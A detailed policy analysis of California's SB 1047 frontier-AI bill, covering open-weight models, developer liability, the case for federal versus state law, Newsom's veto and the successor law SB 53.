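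This works for a model that a company runs on its own servers and lets others use, but not for published weights, because, as Lessig himself explains, the duty ended where the developer's control ended. A start-up running its own copy of Llama would have had no circuit breaker from Meta. It might have gained evidence that Meta had tested the model and published its safety plan, but that is a more modest benefit than the one Lessig described.

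#### Responsibility for modified copies

The harder problem was that developers had to consider what other people might do with a model. Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks. The Understanding AI article points out that fine-tuning can easily remove this training, and that Meta probably cannot stop a stranger from removing it. Meta might still have had to give assurances about the altered versions. The author concluded that "the only way to comply might be to not release an open-weight model".

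The August text softened this by requiring developers to take reasonable care instead of giving assurance, and by covering harm only if their own creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. According to the supporters' summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. A company that fine-tuned a model heavily enough to pass both thresholds took on duties of its own. The companies fought separately over who should be liable for harm done with a cheaper modification.

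The enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so the duties about derivatives did not apply to it. This may have been a drafting mistake, since the supporters' summary treats any modified version as a derivative. Publishers of open-weight models could not have relied on this gap, because the developer's testing had to account for later modifications and the developer could not release the original model if it posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm.

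Suppose Meta had trained a Llama model above the thresholds and wanted to publish it. Meta would have had to assume that someone would remove the model's refusals, and to test what the model could do without them. If the modified model gave an attacker little help beyond what was already public, Meta could have published it. If the modified model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, Meta could not reasonably have published it, but might still have sold access through its own servers, where it could keep the safeguards in place and block suspicious users.

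The bill's rules were the same for open and closed models, but they would have restricted open ones more. Lessig's claim that the bill did "nothing to 'restrict access' to models" is too strong, because the text forbade releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk. Supporters mostly accepted this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped companies from releasing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

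The strength of that argument depends on the danger. The Understanding AI article compares a model to a truck, which someone could turn into a bomb but which no sensible government would ban. A model that helps attackers break into a power company may help defenders even more, and the author could not tell whether a court would let a company count those benefits in its favour. The enrolled text didn't settle this. The word "unreasonable" leaves room to argue that a risk is worth taking, but company lawyers tend to avoid risks they would have to defend in court, so Meta might well have kept back some models that were safe enough to publish. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

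The effect on open research would have depended on how many models crossed the bill's thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the figure in the bill. All the open models that start-ups were using in 2024 would have stayed legal to publish. The next generation might not have, and the likely result, according to the Understanding AI article, was a top tier of closed models and a much weaker tier of open ones. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, a June 2024 essay from the research group Answer.AI, argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, but that it would block all large open-source development if it were changed or interpreted to cover them. The second claim ignores the possibility that a large model might pass its tests.

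Members of the House science committee made nearly the opposite complaint in a later letter, published by the committee's Democrats. They wrote that the bill would not stop someone from publishing a dangerous modified model in another state, from which Californians could download it. They may have been right about foreign publishers, whom California could hardly have policed. If so, the bill would have put Californian publishers at a disadvantage while giving limited protection, which is a stronger objection than the claim that it would end open source.

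#### What opponents still said after August

After the amendments, critics objected mainly that the bill would harm innovation and open-source AI. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice and others, credited supporters with amending the bill "in good faith" but complained that it still regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, warned on 30 August of serious harm to open source. Unlike Meta, it was not training models near the bill's thresholds. The AI Alliance repeated its concerns in a *Public Statement from the AI Alliance on the Possible Veto of SB 1047*.

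The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition compared the bill to making an engine designer "guarantee" that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine. By then the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The comparison also omits that the bill would have covered few AI models. But the coalition was right that developers would have had to consider products that other people had not yet built, and no amendment removed that duty.

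### Google's own open models

The bill threatened Google's interest in open-source AI less than Meta's. According to LAist, Google published BERT, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2018. Google also created TensorFlow, a free software library for building AI systems, and in February 2024 it began publishing its open-weight Gemma models. The largest Gemma model that summer had 27 billion parameters. Meta's largest Llama model had 405 billion and was still below the bill's thresholds. The bill would not have covered Gemma unless Google had made it vastly larger.

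The Google models likely to be covered were future versions of Gemini, which Google kept closed. If Meta had published less, businesses might have turned to paid services such as Gemini, so Google had no clear commercial reason to oppose the bill over open source. None of the published quotations from Google's letter concerns open source. Meta objected in its own name to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in Sherman's letter, which the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes.

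Microsoft was even less involved in this part of the dispute. Its subsidiary GitHub provided the venue for a town hall with Wiener where open-source supporters criticised the bill, but that did not amount to taking a position on it.

### Did Chinese open models overtake American ones?

In mid-August 2024, Ion Stoica, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley and a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. He later became the first signatory of the petition for a veto.

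Stoica was predicting a change of leader in a race that was already close. LAist reported that three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that Stoica had helped devise, were Chinese. The Answer.AI essay said in June that two Chinese models, Qwen 2 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were generally stronger than Llama 3. Meta regained the lead in July with Llama 3.1 405B, which Understanding AI called by far the most powerful open-weight model to date.

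Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models anyway, probably within the year Stoica had predicted. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that many researchers judged better than anything Meta had published. By late September 2026 the best-known open-weight models were Chinese.

This neither confirms nor refutes Stoica's forecast, which was about what would happen if the bill became law, but it does show that the outcome he feared could happen without SB 1047. Anyone who supported the veto to keep American open models ahead did not get that result. The lead evidently depended on other things, such as how much American companies chose to spend on models they would give away.

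The outcome doesn't show that the bill would have been harmless. The Chinese lead might have come sooner or grown larger with SB 1047 in force, particularly if Meta's lawyers had advised against publishing its biggest models. The bill might also have made no difference, because American companies could still have published any model below the thresholds or any larger one that passed its tests.

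## Why did the companies object to holding developers liable?

Both sides accepted that a person who uses AI to attack a power grid should be held responsible. The industry objected because SB 1047 would also have let California sue the company that trained the model, if that company had taken poor precautions. The early versions let the state collect penalties before anyone was harmed. The strength of this objection depends on the version of the bill and on how much liability developers already faced.

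### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The March text of the bill set the hardest test, the "positive safety determination". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a developer ruling out hazardous capabilities had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

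The June text proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) required a developer's safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, including harm from modified copies of the model. In August, Wiener changed the standard to "reasonable care".

A developer that had tried everything and was still unsure about its model could not honestly have given assurance, because assurance concerns the result. It could have met a standard of care by taking sensible precautions, even if its model later contributed to a disaster, because that standard concerns the developer's conduct.

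One provision of the enrolled bill fits this reading less well. It banned releasing a model if there "is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without saying that the developer had to know of the risk or have been careless. A court would probably have asked what a careful developer could have known, but company lawyers could not have been sure of that.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) described developers as liable for harm from models "they directly control". The enrolled text was broader, because the duty of care also covered copies held by other people.

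### What the Attorney General could sue for

Under the June text, the Attorney General could ask a court for damages, a shutdown or the deletion of a model only if harm had occurred or a threat to public safety was imminent. The civil penalty had no such condition, so California could have fined a company for an inadequate safety protocol alone. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

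The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to these sums from the start. In its May letter (published by SIIA, 2024), the coalition acknowledged that the April amendments let the Attorney General decide whether to sue, but complained that they also expressly allowed punitive damages.

The enrolled bill of the California Legislature gave the Attorney General these remedies:

- a penalty of up to 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026;
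- monetary damages, with punitive damages under California's general rule, which requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud;
- injunctions and other court orders;
- legal costs, and any other relief that the court thought appropriate.

Cloud operators faced much smaller penalties for failing to check their customers: up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

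The state could have sought penalties for harms that were not critical harms. If a developer ran an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe and its violation led to one death, the state could have sought the maximum for a first violation, 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would have been $20 million. Damages were the larger exposure because the bill did not cap them.

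The final text still allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. It limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, but it put no such condition on injunctions, which the June text had restricted. The state could therefore have asked a court to stop a release solely because a developer's precautions were poor. For a company waiting to sell an expensive new model, a delay of a few months might have cost more than the fine.

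Another clause would have affected how Google and Microsoft do business. Companies that sell access to AI models usually set the contract terms, which can make the customer responsible for what goes wrong. The enrolled text would have voided any contract, including terms of service, that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its products.

### What negligence law already required

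Developer liability was not a new idea in California. The state's civil code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. An analysis written for the California Legislature in 2025, on a different AI bill called AB 316, sets out what an injured person has to prove:

1. The defendant owed them a duty of care.
2. The defendant breached it.
3. The breach was both the actual and the "proximate" cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.
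4. The injury resulted in damages.

The analysis applies this to an invented company that sells navigation software for self-driving vehicles and skips recommended safety steps to save money.

SB 1047 would have left these claims in place. The March text required the proposed Frontier Model Division to write model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model, so the bill's drafters expected such lawsuits.

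The bill would have added three things to negligence law. It would have let the Attorney General sue, so a case would not have depended on a victim who could afford to bring one. It would have let the state sometimes act before any damage occurred. And it would have settled in advance whether a developer owed any duty concerning what strangers did with its model. In an ordinary negligence case, the developer can deny that it had a duty to protect people from someone else's crime, or argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. Judges look largely at how foreseeable the crime was, and in 2024 they had hardly begun to apply these rules to general-purpose AI.

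The companies would therefore have lost a useful defence. They would have kept the central one, that they had been careful.

The trade associations continued to object to liability after SB 1047. AB 316 would stop a developer or user from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The bill created no state agency and no penalty based on training costs, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed it, arguing that it was premature and would increase liability.

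### The value chain argument

Google's and Microsoft's letters on SB 1047 are known mainly through press accounts, so the fullest public version of the industry's argument comes from the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition. In a March letter, signed and published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the coalition complained that the bill ignored the "AI value chain". This chain includes everyone involved from a model's training to its final use: the developer, the cloud provider, the firm that adapts the model, the firm that builds a product on it, and the user.

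The coalition reasoned that a general-purpose model has countless uses, nearly all of them harmless. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, can help an attacker exploit them or a defender fix them. The developer does not decide how people use the model and cannot foresee or block every misuse, so the coalition concluded that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". Sherman later made much the same objection on Meta's behalf.

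The associations made the same objection after the August amendments. In a 30 August letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association wrote that it would force developers "to anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". They also warned of "perpetually uncertain liability".

That overstated the duty. By then the bill required developers to take reasonable care against mass casualties and comparable harm, but not to prevent fraud, plagiarism or ordinary hacking. The Chamber of Progress page of quotations against the bill includes a similar claim, that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability" for any hostile retraining of their models. The bill set no date on which responsibility for a published model ended, but a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been liable just because someone retrained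 its model.

The associations' better argument was that no standards existed for measuring the risk that people would misuse a frontier model. The bill required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies, but those bodies were still writing it.

Some of the best evidence for the industry's case came from the Assembly committee's staff, who supported the bill. In June they examined the rule that kept the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, nearly a third of the computing that brought a new model under the bill. Leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone could alter a model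 with about one 65-millionth as much text as it was trained on, and the original developer would still have had to guarantee its safety. "It is not clear that this is possible", the staff wrote. Their remedy was to let the state adjust the thresholds from 2027, which would not have helped developers before then.

Google and Microsoft had different interests in the argument against holding developers liable. Google trained its own large models, while Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, for which OpenAI would have been liable. A general rule that moved responsibility from developers to the businesses that deploy AI could therefore have left Microsoft worse off. The coalition avoided this problem by arguing that malicious users should be liable, which would have spared both developers and deployers.

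### Could the user alone carry the responsibility?

Other industries already take precautions against criminals. In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules on sale around Chicago, killing seven people. The manufacturer had not poisoned anyone, but later that year the federal government made drug companies use tamper-resistant packaging. Car makers likewise have to design for crashes, including those that are a driver's fault, though the driver is still responsible, as the poisoner is under the packaging rule.

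The comparison with bottle seals supports a duty only where a workable precaution exists. A seal is cheap, and anyone can see whether it is there. The nearest equivalent for a model on a company's own servers is to have it refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and block accounts. Nothing as reliable exists once a developer publishes a model for others to run, because users can remove its refusals, so the developer's main precaution is testing before release.

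A second problem with the coalition's rule is that someone who causes hundreds of millions of dollars of damage with an AI model is unlikely to have that much money, and may be anonymous or abroad. If only that person is liable, the victims bear the loss. The companies had reason to fear that courts would look for a rich defendant, and a developer's ability to pay does not make it guilty of anything. But when a developer has been careless, it is hard to see why the victims should bear the cost of that carelessness.

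The developer was also the only party that could test the model before its release. A utility company can improve its own defences, but it cannot find out what an unreleased model can do. The staff's doubts about fine-tuning weaken this argument but do not defeat it. A developer cannot try every modification that others might make, but it can remove the safeguards itself and see what the model does without them.

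There is still a case for the state acting before harm occurs. The June analysis quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer, and a company that expects a judgment to bankrupt it has little reason to fear a larger one. This is the best argument for enforcement before harm, but it works only if the state knows which precautions to require, and Anthropic doubted that it did.

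### Anthropic's middle course

Anthropic wrote in its July letter that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so it did not share the coalition's view that the user alone should be liable. It disagreed with Wiener about timing, arguing that AI safety was a young field whose best practices were still a matter for research. Its own safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. If the state fixed the contents of such plans too early, it might enforce the wrong ones.

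Under the proposal, every company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to write and publish a safety plan, but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if the company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would compare the plan with best practice and relevant standards. If the plan fell short in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the company would share liability, even if someone else had partly caused it.

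Anthropic also answered the value chain argument. It agreed that courts would rightly refuse to blame a laptop maker if a terrorist planned an attack on its machine, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent that. But it argued that an AI system can in principle learn to refuse destructive requests, so those who train it have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Elsewhere the letter called the bill mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", the law under which injured people sue. The laptop comparison fits open-weight models better than Anthropic allowed, because people who download them can undo the training that makes them refuse.

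The proposal is weakest when a developer does not believe in the danger. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they doubted, "at their own peril". But everyone else would share the risk, because a sceptical company could publish a thin plan and follow it faithfully, and the state would have no ground to intervene until the threat was imminent or people had been hurt.

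The August amendments adopted part of this design but kept the release ban, the audits and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. In 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which kept many of the transparency requirements but dropped the liability for catastrophes. Lawmakers also cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

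### One attack under four sets of rules

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model that exceeds the bill's thresholds, then publishes the weights. A stranger fine-tunes a copy for $2 million and uses it in 2026 to carry out a cyberattack on an electricity company, causing $600 million of damage. The model gave the stranger abilities that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere, and the developer has never broken the rules before.

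The stranger is liable under all four sets of rules and has also committed a crime, but probably cannot pay. The table shows the developer's position.

| Rules | Could the state act before the attack? | When is the developer liable for the attack? | What could it owe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June text | Yes, with a penalty of up to $15 million | It lacked reasonable assurance about the model and its modified copies, or released the model despite an unreasonable risk | Up to $15 million in penalties, plus damages |
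| August text | Yes, by injunction; a penalty only for an imminent threat | It failed to take reasonable care, and the failure caused the damage | Up to $15 million in penalties, plus damages and possibly punitive damages |
| Negligence law alone | No | Victims prove duty, breach, cause and loss | Damages only |
| Anthropic's proposal | Only over a missing, ignored or misrepresented plan, or an imminent catastrophe | Its plan fell short of best practice, which materially contributed | A share of the damages |

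Under the bill's June text, a stranger who spends $2 million modifying a company's model does not become a "developer". At 2024 prices, that sum bought about 2 × 10^24 computing operations, far below the 3 × 10^25 needed to transfer responsibility, so the original company remains responsible for the modified copy. It is not automatically liable, because the state still has to show a violation.

Under the August text, the developer could argue that the attack came from a model outside the law, because of the drafting gap for copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This argument would probably fail, because the definition of critical harm includes harm that a covered model "materially enabled", and the stranger could not have built the model used in the attack without the original. The state would still have to prove that the developer had been careless and that this had caused the damage.

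Under negligence law alone, the electricity company and its customers would have to sue. The developer would deny that it owed them a duty and blame the stranger's crime. Courts generally refuse negligence damages to people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so a shop that lost a week's sales in the blackout might recover nothing. But if the electricity company won, California law would generally let it collect its whole economic loss from the developer, even if a jury put most of the fault on the stranger. Because SB 1047 preserved existing law, the developer would have faced this lawsuit under the June and August texts as well.

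Under Anthropic's proposal, a fine-tuned model would count as new if the fine-tuning cost at least 10% of what the original model cost, which is $15 million here. The stranger spent only $2 million, so the original developer would again be responsible. In its letter, Anthropic did not explain how a court would divide the $600 million or who would cover the stranger's share. Those questions might matter more to the electricity company than the rest of the proposal.

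In all four cases, a developer that had removed the safeguards itself, tested the model thoroughly and found little danger would probably owe nothing, although the June text would have left the most room for dispute.

An attack that did $400 million of damage would fall below the bill's $500 million threshold for a critical harm. The August text would still have allowed a penalty if the developer's violation had caused the loss and the developer had run an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. Anthropic's proposal kept the $500 million threshold, so its added liability would not apply, and the electricity company would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

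## Why did the companies want federal rules instead of a state law?

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was state legislation, and Microsoft also preferred a national law. Google's preference is less clear. The parts of its June letter quoted in the press are about innovation, and after the veto Crider said the company looked forward to working with both Newsom's AI initiative and the federal government on safeguards.

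The fullest statement of the argument is the letter that OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon made three claims in it:

- a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while national rules would give developers clarity;
- the worst risks, such as biological weapons, are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to manage;
- Washington was already dealing with those risks.

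A reader could accept any one of these and reject the others, and later events have treated them very differently.

### Would differing state laws have been costly?

Kwon gave no example of conflicting state rules, and in August 2024 he could hardly have found one, because no other state had a law like SB 1047. He was worried about what would happen if other states copied California with variations.

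The worry about conflicting state laws makes some sense for AI models. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily make separate versions for California and Texas. If two states had set incompatible requirements for the same training run, the developer could not have met both. But SB 1047 mostly required developers to test, write a plan, hire an auditor and report. Duties like these usually don't conflict. A company can follow the strictest version and satisfy the rest, though it would need more lawyers and paperwork.

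In practice, the strictest large state sets the rule for the whole country, and people in other states, such as Ohio, cannot vote its legislators out. Kwon did not make this argument, although it is a better reason for preferring Congress than the cost of extra paperwork, which is small for a company that spends $100 million on computing for one model.

Other states followed California. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, mentions frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared California's SB 53 with the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state's legislature had passed. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's gave them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent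 danger. The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in New York, compared with $1 million in California.

A company can meet both states' ordinary deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The gap in penalties has also narrowed. Before signing New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut its penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report to several agencies, but the two states' rules have become more alike, whereas "patchwork" suggests rules that diverge.

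The tech trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because he expects companies to adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

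Hardly any of those 131 laws deal with catastrophic risk. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave a more convincing example of conflicting laws at a panel on 1 December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. That is a real conflict, but it affects companies that run websites and apps, not the training of a frontier model.

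### Did the worst risks need federal expertise?

Kwon wrote that federal bodies were best placed to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He named the National Security Council, the Department of Commerce and its AI Safety Institute, and the defence and intelligence agencies. He argued that states would dilute scarce expertise in these risks if they competed with those bodies for specialists. He added that the balance between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, which are federal responsibilities.

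OpenAI's best argument is that judging whether a model helps someone design a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, which a state attorney general does not normally have. A company that found an alarming capability might also hesitate to describe it to a state office with weaker security.

But SB 1047 left most of the technical work, including the tests, with the developers. California would have needed enough expertise to write rules for auditors and win a lawsuit, which is not trivial but is much less than running a weapons laboratory requires. The bill also covered cyberattacks on infrastructure such as electricity networks, which states already help regulate.

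In the United States, some dangerous technologies are regulated only by the federal government, while states have acted first on others. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about a Californian law, that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety at nuclear power plants. But New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, which covers chemical plants, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, about ten years before the federal government issued a comparable rule. The nuclear precedent supports OpenAI's case for federal rules only up to a point, because Congress had created a federal agency that licensed every nuclear plant. In 2024 the federal government had more AI expertise than California, but no agency could license AI models and it had very little authority over developers.

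Kwon ended by writing that AI was a change on the scale of the telephone or the internet, and that the federal government was the main regulator of both. But state commissions regulated local telephone service for most of the twentieth century, and with no general federal privacy law, states have written many of the rules on what internet companies may do with personal data.

### Were federal standards already on the way?

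As evidence of federal progress, OpenAI cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, three international declarations and a group of bills in Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar claim the next day in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling the bill premature and saying it would duplicate federal efforts.

Kwon wrote that lawmakers in Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", and he named three that OpenAI supported. None of them fits that description:

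- the Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress;
- the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to computing and other resources for AI research;
- the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have paid for training and education.

These may all have been good ideas, but none would have made a developer test a model or take care before releasing it. The executive order did require companies to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. But Biden's successor could revoke the order, and a company could abandon its voluntary commitments.

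Wiener had answered the argument for federal rules before OpenAI made it, in a reply to Lofgren on 11 August. He wrote that Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks, apart from its law on TikTok, and that California had acted on data privacy, social media and net neutrality because Congress had not. Lofgren had also objected that the standards the bill relied on did not exist yet. Wiener pointed to a draft that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in July, and argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything.

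Wiener made the same case to OpenAI. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the problem, but said it had not done so and he doubted it would. He added that California would never have passed its privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning. He also said the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the Attorney General's role only as things that should not belong to a state.

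In February 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce published a reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, which called Wiener's comparison with privacy and social media a false equivalence and said that federal authorities "are actively taking action" on AI. As evidence it cited the Biden order and the standards that the AI Safety Institute had written under it. Donald Trump had revoked the order on 20 January. OpenAI's three bills had lapsed when the previous Congress ended, and in June the administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name.

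Wiener was right about Congress, which by early December 2026 still had not passed a safety law for frontier models. Although OpenAI could not have known in August 2024 who would win the presidential election, it could have seen that almost nothing on its list was binding.

Kwon also did not say whether OpenAI would support a federal law with SB 1047's audits or its ban on releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk. Wiener therefore could not tell whether the company objected to these rules or to a state making them.

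### What did Newsom accept?

Newsom showed sympathy for the industry while the bill was still before the legislature, warning at a Berkeley summit in May 2024 that over-regulation could put California in "a perilous position". His objections in the veto message he sent to the Senate on 29 September (Newsom 2024) were more selective than that remark suggests.

Governor Newsom agreed with the trade associations that training cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also accepted that the bill might curtail innovation. His position was close to the industry's view that the law should regulate uses instead of models. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a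 large system, regardless of whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting.

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models when small ones can be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a law that covers more models, which hardly any opponent of the bill wanted. His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions is weaker. A developer would have tested each model for dangerous capabilities, not each use of it, and a person seeking help with a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot. Whether a system is used in a "high-risk environment" is a useful question for software that screens job applicants or approves loans, but not for the dangers SB 1047 addressed.

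Newsom rejected the federal argument, disagreeing with people who said "California does not have a role" in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence and science. He cited the AI Safety Institute's work as one source of that evidence, not as a reason for the state to leave regulation to the federal government. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

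Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, as the companies wanted, but not for the reason OpenAI had put first. He did not mention liability, open-weight models or companies leaving the state.

On the same day, Newsom appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group, to study frontier models. Its final report came out in June 2025 and became the basis for SB 53.

### Did OpenAI and Microsoft oppose every state AI law?

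In the same weeks, the California Legislature was considering another ambitious AI bill, AB 3211 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, which dealt with content that people might mistake for real photographs, video or sound. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the June version required generative AI providers to put imperceptible watermarks in their systems' output. The watermarks had to be as hard as possible to remove and able to carry data about the content's origin. That version also imposed duties on large online platforms.

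Reuters reported on 26 August, five days after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, that OpenAI supported California's AI watermarking bill (*OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, 2024). Two days later, Jackson reported that Microsoft and Adobe had also written in support (*OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*, 2024).

TechNet, to which OpenAI belonged, however, opposed the bill in a joint letter to Wicks on 26 August with the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and NetChoice (TechNet, 2024). The associations began by arguing that the subject needed national standards "rather than a state by state approach" and that California should let the process under Biden's executive order run its course. Most of the letter, though, is about feasibility. The associations said that no technology could reliably label every piece of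 audio and video on a large platform, and that very few cameras could record the required data.

On the same day that TechNet opposed a California bill by arguing for federal rules instead, one of its members, OpenAI, was in the news for backing the bill. OpenAI's support was consistent with its letter, in which Kwon had said that states could write targeted laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

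OpenAI's support for AB 3211, California's watermarking bill, undercuts its argument that state laws would create a patchwork of conflicting rules. An image made in one state can reach every other state within seconds, so conflicting rules on watermarks would be at least as troublesome as conflicting rules on safety plans. That leaves its national security argument against SB 1047, which does distinguish the risk of a bioweapon from that of a fake photograph.

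If Jackson's report is right, Microsoft did not always prefer national law either, and could back a state bill that suited it. Microsoft and Adobe had helped to found the coalition behind a leading technical standard for provenance data, and OpenAI had recently joined its steering committee, so all three had already invested in the kind of technology the bill would require. They may also have sincerely supported the bill. AB 3211 never became law, though California enacted a narrower watermarking statute, SB 942, that year.

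### What happened when California wrote a narrower bill?

SB 53 is a better test, because it covered the same risks as SB 1047 but left out most of what the companies had attacked. The Senate passed an early version 37–0. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the new law built on the working group's recommendations.

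| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as amended in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Content of the safety plan | Must guard against unreasonable risk | The company describes its own approach |
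| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
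| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

Several of these changes match what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15 days and the exclusion of contractors. Other changes were less favourable to the companies. In July the bill counted only risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but by September the casualty threshold had fallen to 50. Developers also had to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they used only internally.

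SB 53 addressed the patchwork complaint by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the California rules, if the federal standard aims to reduce catastrophic risk and is at least as strict.

#### The companies

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It told the Assembly committee that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic therefore shared OpenAI's preference for federal rules but agreed with Wiener that California should act. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill.

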